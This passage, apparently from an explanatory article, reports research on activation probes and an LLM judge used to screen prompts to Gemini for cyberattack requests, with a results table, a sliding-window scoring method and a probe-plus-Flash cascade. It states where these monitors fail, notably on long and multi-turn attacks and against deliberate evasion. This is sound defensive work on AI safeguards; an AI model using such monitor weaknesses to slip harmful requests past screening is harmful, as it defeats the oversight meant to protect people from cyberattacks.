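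Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ its attention weight. Dividing by the weights inside the window means that text elsewhere can't dilute a window's score, and averaging over ten tokens dampens accidental peaks. The results on new prompts were:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
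| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 21.93% |
| Sliding windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better than the new design, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The sliding-window probe was trained only on short prompts, so its success on long ones comes from how it combines scores. It still missed about a quarter of the attacks that unfolded over several turns. None of the designs reliably stops people who try to evade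 it.

Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether Gemini uses the directions their probes read. This matters little for screening prompts, as long as the company keeps testing the probe on the kinds of traffic it will meet. They needed only a realistic test that exposed the failure to arrive at the new design, not a better account of how Gemini represents cyberattacks.

The best results came from combining a probe with a language model. The probe lets a prompt through if its score is below one threshold and flags it if the score is above another. Only the prompts in between go to Gemini, which judges whether they are harmful. Passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, which is possible only because the two make mistakes on different prompts. A combination of this kind could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost,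 but most of the error bars overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.
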